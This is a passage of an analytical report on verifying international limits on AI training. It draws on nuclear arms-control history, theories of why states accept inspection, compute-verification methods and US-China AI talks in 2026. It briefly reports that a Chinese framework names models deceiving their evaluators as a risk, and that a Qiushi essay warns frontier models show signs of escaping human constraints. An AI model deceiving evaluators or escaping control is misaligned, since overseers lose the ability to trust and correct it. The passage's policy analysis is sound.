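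Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whom the public did not elect, had the final say in both 2009 and 2013. Rouhani's election mattered because it brought in negotiators whom foreign governments took seriously and let Khamenei change course without admitting he had been wrong. A change below the top of an autocracy can therefore be enough to start a deal if the ruler permits it.

### How inspectors lost access in Iran

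Political change in the United States then undid much of the Iran nuclear deal. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. The withdrawal removed much of the sanctions relief that had made inspection worthwhile for Iran.

Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring, under a law its parliament had passed after assassins killed a leading nuclear scientist. It removed IAEA cameras in June 2022 and barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors in September 2023.

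In June 2025, Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to justify the attack. The United States bombed Iran's main enrichment plants the same month. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left in early July. Some returned in August, but not to the bombed enrichment plants, so the IAEA could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade.

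In Cairo in September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a new arrangement for inspections. Britain, France and Germany had already begun restoring UN sanctions, which took effect at the end of that month. Iran declared the arrangement void in November after the IAEA's board demanded more information. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, before the agency had determined what had happened to Iran's uranium.

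The case contradicts the popular expectation, because an autocracy accepted unusually intrusive inspection and a democracy left the agreement while inspectors were still reporting compliance. Vaynman's argument explains when rivals sign agreements, but it is less useful for explaining how long agreements last. Leadership turnover makes a rival worth testing, but it can also bring in someone who rejects the bargain. Once sites that a state opened to inspectors have been bombed, its next government will probably need a much stronger guarantee before reopening them.

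### Which leaders can get an agreement accepted at home

Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty because he had no realistic chance of winning the required two-thirds vote. Research on hawks, who favour confrontation with rivals, and doves, who favour compromise, helps explain why some leaders have this problem and others do not. Many scholars argue that hawks find it easier to make peace, citing President Nixon's 1972 visit to communist China. Voters assume that a lifelong anti-communist would not negotiate without good reason.

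Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that American doves can also get arms treaties approved, but at a higher price. In their model, each politician weighs domestic spending against military strength:

U = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

Here m is the share of resources the country spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and g is how hawkish the politician is. The first part is the share left for other uses, and the second is the benefit of being strong relative to the rival. The politician's preferred level of military spending is therefore √(g × f) − f.

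Suppose both countries spend 0.2. If the rival cuts nothing, a dove with a g of 0.5 would still like to spend only about 0.12, while a hawk with a g of 1 would like to spend about 0.25. The dove might therefore sign a treaty knowing the rival will cheat, because the treaty gives cover for cuts the dove wants anyway. Senators who haven't seen the intelligence can't tell whether a dovish president is signing because the rival is trustworthy or because the president wants the cuts regardless.

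A respected defence specialist in the Senate can solve the problem by endorsing the treaty. The president may have to win that endorsement with higher spending on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. In the model, other senators can believe the endorsement even if they know about this concession, provided the specialist is hawkish enough to reject a dangerous treaty.

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. Nixon easily won approval for the first strategic arms agreements with the Soviet Union in 1972. Jimmy Carter came close to winning support for their successor by offering more defence spending, until crises including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan meant he would have had to concede too much. George W. Bush easily won approval for a short treaty with Russia in 2003, while Obama had to promise a major modernisation of nuclear weapons to get New START approved in 2010.

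Bush's treaty had no inspection rules of its own, and the Senate approved it by 95 votes to none. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year and passed by 71 to 26. Senators' trust in the president seems to have mattered more than how strict the inspections were, although an earlier treaty's inspections were still running when the Senate approved Bush's treaty in 2003. So a dovish president can't count on strict verification to win over sceptics.

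The pattern may differ in autocracies. Goldfien argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) that a hawk's credibility with voters matters only if voters can remove the leader. An autocrat has less need to convince the public, so a dove can act on a preference for compromise. Generals and party officials may still hold the autocrat to account, but they usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves. Foreign governments should therefore prefer to negotiate with hawks in democracies, who can win approval at home, and with doves in autocracies, who are keener to reach a deal.

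Goldfien finds a democratic hawk paired with an autocratic dove in two cases: Reagan and Gorbachev, and Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat, who made peace in the late 1970s. In both, a reputation for toughness helped the elected leader at home, while the autocrat had more freedom to make bold offers. The two rivalries differed in many other ways, which makes the similarity more impressive. But both cases involved the same pairing and ended in success, so they can't show how often other pairings fail.

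Nixon's visit to China fits the theory poorly because his host, Mao Zedong, was hardly a dove. China and the Soviet Union had fought on their border in 1969, and a shared enemy may have mattered more to Mao than any willingness to compromise. The Iran deal fits better. Rouhani was more dovish than his predecessor and had Khamenei's permission to negotiate, while Obama was a dove in a democracy who could not offer the Senate enough to get a treaty ratified. Only 42 senators supported his side when opponents tried to block the deal in September 2015. That was enough to save the deal then, but his successor was still free to abandon it without asking Congress.

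## What inspecting AI training would expose

A leader who can get inspection accepted at home still has to decide what inspectors may see, and that decision depends heavily on the technology. An inspector can count missile silos without learning much else, but checking what a laboratory does with its microbes may reveal most of the laboratory's work. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), attribute such differences to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

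### Distinguishability and integration

Military and civilian versions of a technology are easy to tell apart if they look different, come from different production lines, operate in different places and take a long time to convert. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no freighter carries. Biotechnology is at the other extreme. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors need closer access when the uses are harder to tell apart from outside.

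Close inspection is riskier for a state when the inspected technology is used in many weapons and civilian industries. When weapons share a technology, an inspector who examines one may find weaknesses in the others, or notice unrelated equipment nearby. Inspections of civilian factories can reveal trade secrets and how quickly the country could arm itself in a war. Nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at a reactor learns almost nothing about the host's aircraft or tanks.

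| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Inspection is risky but often unnecessary (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Inspection is necessary and tolerable (nuclear technology) | Inspection is necessary but too risky (anti-satellite and cyber weapons) |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination the "dead zone". They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

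The most persuasive episodes are those in which a technology changed and the prospects for agreement changed with it. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles, so when the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credited spy satellites for this. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped, but cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that distinguished the rockets by their design and launch facilities. Spy satellites arrived in the same decade that the missiles and space rockets diverged, so it is hard to say how much each change mattered.

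Space technology changed in the opposite direction. In the 1960s American officials were confident they could recognise a weapon in orbit. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites were doing more military and commercial work. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon, and the United States could not find a way to prove it wasn't one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American satellites.

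The evidence for the dead zone is thinner. Only five episodes fall in it, and in one of them states did reach an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, though without verification. Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of an agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, but the lack of one on hypersonic vehicles as neutral, because states had other reasons not to want one. The theory seems better at explaining what kind of inspection states will accept than at proving that some agreements are impossible.

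### Where AI training belongs

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They argue that military and civilian AI systems will look alike, so inspectors could tell them apart only with access to a system's inner workings. They expect states to refuse that access because similar algorithms will run many of their other weapons and products. This prediction is an extrapolation, since Vaynman and Volpe's data leave out technologies that only improve other weapons. It also concerns AI in general rather than training specifically.

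How distinguishable training is depends on the rule inspectors have to check. A ban on training for military purposes would be extremely hard to verify, because military and civilian developers can use the same chips and methods, and can adapt a finished model to a new purpose with far less computing than it took to train. A limit on the size of all training runs would be easier to verify, because inspectors could ignore each run's purpose. They would still have to tell large training runs from a data centre's other work, such as answering users' questions.

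*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that satellite images show a data centre's rough scale but not what its chips are computing. Similarly, an American official said in 1967 that intelligence could often find nuclear plants, but only inspection could usually establish what went on inside them. Under a size limit, then, AI training is about as distinguishable as nuclear technology.

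AI is much more integrated, however. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls AI a general-purpose capability and argues that treating it as a class of weapons to count and cap is a category error. This goes too far as an objection to limits on training, since inspectors can count chips whether or not AI is a weapon, but AI's generality is a good reason to expect inspection to be sensitive. The same model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, may underlie a chatbot, a programming tool and an intelligence system, so a rival who copied them would learn something about all three.

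AI training therefore belongs in the dead zone, but close to the border with nuclear technology, because the largest runs need expensive equipment at a limited number of sites. Training would become less integrated if developers did it at separate sites with no military work or outside customers. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. They judged that verification of AI-enabled weapons would remain limited even then.

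### What a state would have to open

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to establish that the computing a state declares is accurately described and follows the rules, and that there is no large-scale computing it hasn't declared. "Large-scale" here means thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do both tasks by itself:

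- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do
- network taps, which sample the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as the chips' power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cover much of the same material but emphasize physical access more, which they argue can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Apart from intelligence gathering, which needs no permission, the two proposals would require the host to grant four main kinds of access.

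| Access | What it can show | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and locations | How much computing power the state has, and whether the chips stay where it said they were | Targets for attack, and the armed forces' share of the chips |
| Data centre visits | Whether the equipment matches the declaration | The building's layout and how the chips are connected |
| Records of computing work | What the chips were used for, and how much computing each job took | Weights, algorithms, customers' data and military projects |
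| Interviews with staff | Whether employees' accounts agree with the declaration | Unreleased research and anything else the staff know |

Researchers disagree about how sensitive chip locations are. Baker and colleagues consider them much less sensitive than records of use, because a competitor can't build a model just by knowing where the chips are. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that depend on AI to object to a rival knowing where all their chips are. The first view is probably right for large commercial data centres, which are hard to hide anyway, and the second for military ones, which may not be. Harack and colleagues want researchers to explore a compromise in which inspectors check chips in sealed, monitored containers, which the host could then move to secret locations.

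An inspector walking through a data centre would see racks and cables, and Harack and colleagues think it very unlikely that someone using only their own senses would learn anything highly sensitive. A company might still regard the way it connects its chips as a trade secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as already feasible, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. With millions of AI chips in use, inspectors could realistically check each site thoroughly once and then return to examine samples.

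Visits also can't show what the chips have computed, so the records matter most. Inspectors would use them to add up the time a site's chips were available, subtract the time spent on work they had confirmed, and see whether enough was left for a forbidden training run.

Suppose inspectors review 90 days of activity at a site with 100,000 chips, a total of 216 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10²⁶ as the size at which governments had begun to apply extra scrutiny. To rule out a run that large, inspectors would have to account for at least 68% of the site's chip-hours. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations, they would have to account for about 97%.

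These figures are only illustrative, and real inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time at all of a country's sites. But the figures show that a stricter limit requires more disclosure. A host could leave its most secret military work out of the records if the limit were loose, but would have to include even small projects if it were strict.

Inspectors come close to a developer's secrets when they try to confirm a record. Power readings reveal little by themselves, but to check them against a declared training run, Baker and colleagues propose having trusted chips repeat random parts of the run, which requires the developer's code and data. Network taps are useful only if the data passing between chips is unencrypted or the host shares the key. If the data centre serves outside customers, the records may include what those customers typed.

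Inspectors could verify some rules with much less disclosure because those rules restrict what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently take part in a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes similar restrictions. It would also require chips to be switched off wherever inspectors could not get enough assurance about their use, which would protect the owners' secrets but leave them unable to use the chips.

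Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, which means many people would know about a large project. Inspectors could limit what they learn by asking only questions agreed in advance. But these methods depend on employees feeling free to talk, and fewer people will know about each project as AI takes over more of the research. Confidential conversations between citizens and foreign officials may also alarm an autocratic government more than a visit to a machine room would.

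### Confirming a fact without showing the data

Inspectors don't need to possess a model's weights. They need to know whether the model complies with the rules, and cryptography may be able to tell them that without giving them the weights. Harack and colleagues describe a system that would work roughly as follows:

1. As the host's chips work, approved equipment computes a short string of characters from the code and data. The string doesn't reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different string.
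2. The inspectors keep the string, and the host keeps the data.
3. Later, the host sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
4. The neutral data centre computes the string again to confirm that the data is the same.
5. It runs the agreed tests, and only the results leave the building.

The arrangement also protects the inspectors' secrets. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and a developer who knew the questions could prepare the model for them.

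The AI chips themselves could produce the strings, using a feature called confidential computing. This lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program that both have examined, without revealing the data to each other. Separate equipment on the network could produce the strings instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording such strings, timestamped, for all traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. The host would later have to show that its declared work matches that traffic.

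Harack and colleagues offer these methods as a direct reply to Vaynman and Volpe, whose pessimism about AI they attribute partly to overlooking such methods. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that the United States and China could use them to verify a treaty without revealing their secrets. This reply is good in principle. Integration makes inspection risky because inspectors see more than they need, and a system that released only a verdict would remove most of that risk. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, such a system would raise the chance of detecting a violation without making an attack more attractive.

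But the verdict itself can be sensitive. If tests showed that a country's best model was much weaker than its rivals believed, they would expose the kind of weakness Britain wanted to hide from inspectors in the 1930s. Cryptography can't hide a fact that the treaty requires inspectors to establish. Cryptography also works best for rules that a computer can apply. Baker and colleagues warn that confidentiality is harder to protect if people have to examine a model and decide what to test next.

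The technology is only partly ready. Some leading AI chips already have confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic to test a model confidentially. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current versions are secure enough for agreements between hostile states, and replacing millions of chips would be very expensive. Developers could instead add separate devices to existing chips, and Harack and colleagues think that designing and installing these might take only months of focused work. That estimate looks optimistic, because precise monitoring could require a device for every chip.

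Progress since then has mostly been in design. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system that could be fitted quickly to existing data centres. Network taps would record the work, and computers supplied by each side would repeat parts of it and compare results. Cankaya also asks other researchers whether they agree on the system's objectives and the threats it should withstand, so the field had not settled what to build when the paper was published in June 2026.

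All these designs still need a cooperative host state. It would have to declare its chips and what they are used for, let the other side examine its equipment, install monitoring devices and help run the neutral data centre. It would also have to believe that the devices did only what their designers said, which a government has good reason to doubt after American technicians hid antennas in UN inspectors' equipment in Iraq. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, openly published designs that both sides can examine, with samples taken apart to check them. The inspected state would then rely on its own engineers' examination instead of the inspectors' discretion, which is probably easier for a rival to accept.

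### How AI training differs from weapons programmes

Private companies own most of the large data centres, whereas governments owned the missile bases and most of the weapons factories that Cold War inspectors visited. Chemical weapons inspectors already visit thousands of private plants, but few chemical companies hold anything as important to their country's power as the weights of a leading AI model. A data centre may also hold the data of customers from many countries, whose governments have not agreed to the inspection. And a company may worry as much about a leak to a competitor at home as about one to a foreign state.

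Rules on frontier AI could at least focus on the five to ten largest companies, Belfield estimated in 2024. The supply chain for advanced chips is also narrow. At many stages only one to three companies make the necessary product, compared with six to 59 for each nuclear-related good under export controls. Belfield proposes using this as leverage by allowing only countries that accept oversight to import advanced chips. That could work on countries that need to buy chips, but less well on one that can make its own.

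A few states also hold most of the chips, which makes an agreement simpler to negotiate but harder to impose. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could work even though the nuclear powers kept their most important sites closed, because its main purpose was to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI agreement with the same exemption would leave out most of the world's frontier training. The strongest states would have to accept inspection themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty.

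The most important difference between inspecting AI training and inspecting nuclear material or missiles is that the evidence inspectors need may itself be the secret. IAEA inspectors could account for Brazil's uranium without seeing how its centrifuges worked, and American inspectors at Votkinsk could identify a missile without learning how to build one. The closest equivalent for AI is counting chip-hours, which measures how much computing went into a job. But if the rule concerns what a model can do or what data went into it, the evidence is the weights, code and data themselves, and anyone who copies the weights has a working model.

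AI training leaves less physical evidence than nuclear work. Nuclear inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium on a wall long after the work has stopped. After a training run, the building and chips look much as they did before, so inspectors depend on records made during the run. States that want to verify a limit on training therefore have to install much of the verification system before it begins.

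### Can political will be treated separately?

Most technical proposals set politics aside. Scher and Thiergart assume "substantial political will" and ask what would then be feasible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track and control AI chips, assesses technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections. Harack and colleagues consider politics at more length, but they too conclude that a robust system is possible within a few years if the leading states pursue it seriously.

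This is a reasonable way to organise research. Engineers can't make governments cooperate, but they can have a workable system ready if governments decide to. The Chemical Weapons Convention took decades to negotiate partly because verification was so difficult, so better verification methods can allow agreements that were not possible before.

A government's willingness to be inspected depends on what inspection would expose. The same government might accept a count of its chips, hesitate over network taps and refuse to hand over its code. As a prediction, "feasible with political will" therefore leaves out much of the problem, because the verification designs that reveal most need the most political will.

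Timing makes this worse. Scher and Thiergart are right that physical access can replace missing technology, but that means asking governments for the most access when the technology is least ready. An AI disaster might persuade rival leaders to act within weeks. If nobody had built the confidential systems by then, those leaders would have to choose between intrusive inspection and weak verification. But building the systems takes money and cooperation beforehand, when leaders have less reason to provide either.

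A similar problem arises once an agreement is in force. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala's Alva Myrdal Centre, points out that states have often been unwilling to request a challenge inspection of a country with a powerful protector. It proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Governments would then need less courage later, but they would have to agree in advance to inspections that none of them could stop.

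Some preparations need little political will. Governments can pay for research, keep AI data centres away from military bases and let independent scientists from rival countries work on shared designs. These steps would also help test a government's motives for refusing inspection. If it rejected even a well-tested system that revealed only whether it was complying, fear for its secrets would no longer be a convincing explanation. Its objection would more likely be to the limit itself or to any outside authority over its AI industry.

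## What the accounts predict for the United States and China

Nobody has yet offered Washington or Beijing a well-tested system of that kind, so their motives for keeping inspectors out are still debatable. But the two governments agreed on some smaller measures in 2026, which provide a first chance to compare the explanations with events. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) describes the United States and China as the two countries building the world's most advanced AI systems, so an agreement on frontier training would mean little without both.

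### Five predictions

Tallberg and Vikberg's results suggest that the United States and China would differ little over an inspectorate with a narrow task, such as counting chips, and that China would mainly resist an AI organisation that could extend its own mandate. The popular view of regime type, by contrast, predicts that the United States will accept inspectors more readily than China because it is a democracy.

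If fear of exposure matters most, both governments would accept measures roughly from least to most revealing, and whether a government is elected would make no direct difference. They would report incidents to each other before comparing testing methods, and would allow inspection of weights and code last.

Accounts based on identity and ideology predict that each country will cooperate on AI mainly with states that share its principles. Rivals might still inspect each other, but they would prefer narrow, reciprocal checks to inspection by an international body that exercises judgement.

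The account based on sovereignty predicts that a government that puts sovereignty first will insist on a voluntary arrangement that binds both sides equally, and will refuse to give an international body authority over its laboratories. The account based on political change predicts that talks will advance when new leaders or serious unrest make a rival's policy look less settled, and will otherwise stall.

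### What each government has said

American statements about international oversight of AI have mostly been hostile. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China signed. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

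China has sounded much keener. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later Xi Jinping warned that AI could escape human control. Xi called for a consensus-based global framework with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants an international agreement to prevent superintelligence and was looking for encouraging statements, so its selection is one-sided.

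An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in November 2026, warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. *Qiushi* is written largely for party members, so the essay is probably better evidence of real concern than a speech to foreign guests. But a government that worries about losing control of AI may still not want foreigners to inspect its laboratories.

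Xi has also set limits on what China will accept. In July 2026 he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above others', according to a column in Jewish World Review. The column argues that Beijing sees writing the rules as a source of geopolitical power. A consensus-based framework would also let China block rules it disliked.

### Notification, shared testing and inspection

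Reports on "AI safety cooperation" often don't distinguish between three measures that require very different amounts of access. With notification, a government tells its rival about a serious incident but decides what to disclose. With shared testing, the two sides compare methods of evaluating models, but each tests its own. Inspection is the only one of the three that lets outsiders check whether a declaration is true.

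The talks began before Trump's second term. Officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that nuclear weapons should always remain under human control. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue. Beijing announced the dialogue as a result of the summit, but Washington issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026).

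In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* reports that China did not publicly endorse the idea at first. American officials kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel, according to the White House statement described in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name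 does not mean that the talks concern only systems more capable than people.

Just before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the agreed channel was not yet operational. The governments were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Shared testing had made less progress. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange might involve little more than discussion, and it would not require either side to let the other run a test.

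The main result on AI from Shenzhen concerned military use. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). This goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, at least on paper. The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

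TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person must do to count as involved, since even an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour from a software-generated list is involved in some sense.

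| Measure | Agreed by December 2026? | In operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Yes, in September 2026 | Not by mid-November |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Yes, as a principle, according to Bessent | No announced way to monitor it |
| Shared testing | Expected by American officials | No exchange announced |
| Inspection of AI training | No | No |

Most of the details come from American officials, who had reason to present the summits as successes, so the table is more likely to overstate than understate the agreement.

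### What experts on both sides have proposed

Unofficial talks have gone further than the governments have, but not as far as inspection. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published recommendations, described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

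Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed a ban on letting AI decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two governments could otherwise use the term for very different levels of automation.

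Despite the comparison with nuclear safeguards, these proposals don't include an international inspectorate like the IAEA. They resemble Cold War crisis hotlines more than the INF Treaty. They would also be extremely hard to verify, because satellite images can't show whether a person or a program chose a target. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao expects mutual transparency about nuclear and other strategic weapons to remain difficult in the near term, and lists verification among the obstacles.

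Even a hotline might go unanswered in a crisis. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points to February 2023, when Chinese officials refused American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. She argues that Chinese officials won't communicate with Washington in a crisis until the top leadership has settled on a response. That may take days, and an AI cyberattack could leave only minutes to respond.

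Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to study verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by twelve of them, examines how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and concludes that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing. Scholars can discuss such ideas without committing their governments, so the paper is better evidence that the subject is open to discussion in China than that Beijing would accept any particular check.

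### How the predictions fare

None of these events directly tests a state's willingness to admit inspectors. The comparison below therefore uses the steps short of inspection, and a match means only that those steps are consistent with the account.

| Account | Prediction | Record to December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime type | The United States is more open than China to outside checks | Neither has accepted inspection, and Washington rejects international control | Not supported |
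| Fear of exposure | Measures that reveal least come first | Notification agreed, shared testing expected, no inspection | Fits, but other accounts predict it too |
| Identity and ideology | Each state works mainly with those that share its principles | The United States signed a declaration with nine partners, but also made agreements with China | Partly fits |
| Sovereignty | Arrangements are voluntary and equal, with no outside authority | Statements and a bilateral channel, with no enforcement | Fits, but barely tested |
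| Political change | Talks advance after new leaders or unrest | Talks took place under both Biden and Trump, with Xi in power throughout | Weak fit |

China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization may conflict with Tallberg and Vikberg's version of the regime-type argument, which expects autocrats to fear organisations with broad purposes. Because their theory concerns the authority that members give up, China's support would be unsurprising if the organisation took decisions by consensus and had a weak secretariat, but it would be strong evidence against the theory if the organisation could inspect or outvote its members.

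The order of the steps fits fear of exposure well. Sheehan points out that testing a model for a dangerous ability may differ little from working out how to build that ability, so even an exchange of methods could reveal something sensitive. However, notification is also the least burdensome measure and takes away the least control, so any cautious government would start with it.

Notification could still provide a sharper test once the channel is working, because a government that reports an accident at one of its laboratories reveals a weakness. If fear of exposure dominates, each side is likely to report mainly incidents that the other would notice anyway, such as an attack that crosses the border.

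The best evidence for the identity and ideology accounts is the San Francisco Declaration, which covers the protection of technology, infrastructure and supply chains for AI. The United States signed it on 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to A News, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission planned to join.

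The members are friends only in a loose sense. Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies, and the group has no common religion, region or legal tradition. Their ties to Washington and their places in the supply chain explain the membership better than shared identity does, much as Gibbons's argument about American leadership would suggest. The declaration also aims to stop theft and smuggling, so it doesn't show whether the members would open their laboratories to each other.

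Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, asked about the declaration, said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming exclusive groups. The State Department has said that the initiative behind the declaration isn't meant to isolate any country. China has an interest in objecting to a group that leaves it out, but the objection suggests that an AI inspectorate created by this group would have little chance of entering China.

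The record also fits the sovereignty account, but only in that neither government has given up anything. The account would be tested if either government offered inspections on equal terms. China has appealed to equality in nuclear and chemical negotiations, and if it refused such an offer, that argument would look like a pretext.

Political change explains the 2026 agreements less well than any other account except regime type. Trump's return in 2025 was a major change in American policy, so Vaynman could count the agreements as a delayed response to it. But talks had begun under Biden, and Sun thinks both American parties recognise the need for them. The Republican losses in the November 2026 midterms came too late to explain the September agreement. AI changed faster than the leadership did, which may explain the agreements better.

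### Outside access to AI laboratories at home

Before a government can show foreigners what its AI companies are doing, it must be able to find out itself. China has more legal power to do so than the United States. Its binding rules on generative AI let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, according to Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express. Some security assessments must happen before a company launches a service.

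These powers depend on whether a company offers AI to the public in mainland China. They probably would not cover a model that a company trained only for its own research or for the armed forces. China's newer AI Safety Governance Framework asks developers to check safety during training and names risks such as models deceiving their evaluators, but it is only guidance. Neither the framework nor the binding rules give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory.

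The United States has less AI law than China but more outside access. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed such laws, but federal bills have stalled. The main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

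American companies have voluntarily given outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR staff's reports but can't veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The assessors publish independently but work within an agreed scope.

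Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require outside testing. He proposes placing evaluators inside laboratories with continuing access to training, and setting checkpoints for models that show certain dangerous abilities. In November he outlined legislation that would also let the government block risky training. Until Congress passes a similar law, a company that admits evaluators can presumably decline to renew the arrangement.

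### Does access at home make foreign inspection easier?

Domestic access for evaluators could make international inspection easier to carry out. A laboratory that already keeps full records of its training runs and is used to hosting evaluators would have less to change when a treaty took effect. IAEA inspectors similarly rely on the accounts of nuclear material that states under comprehensive safeguards must keep for the agency to check.

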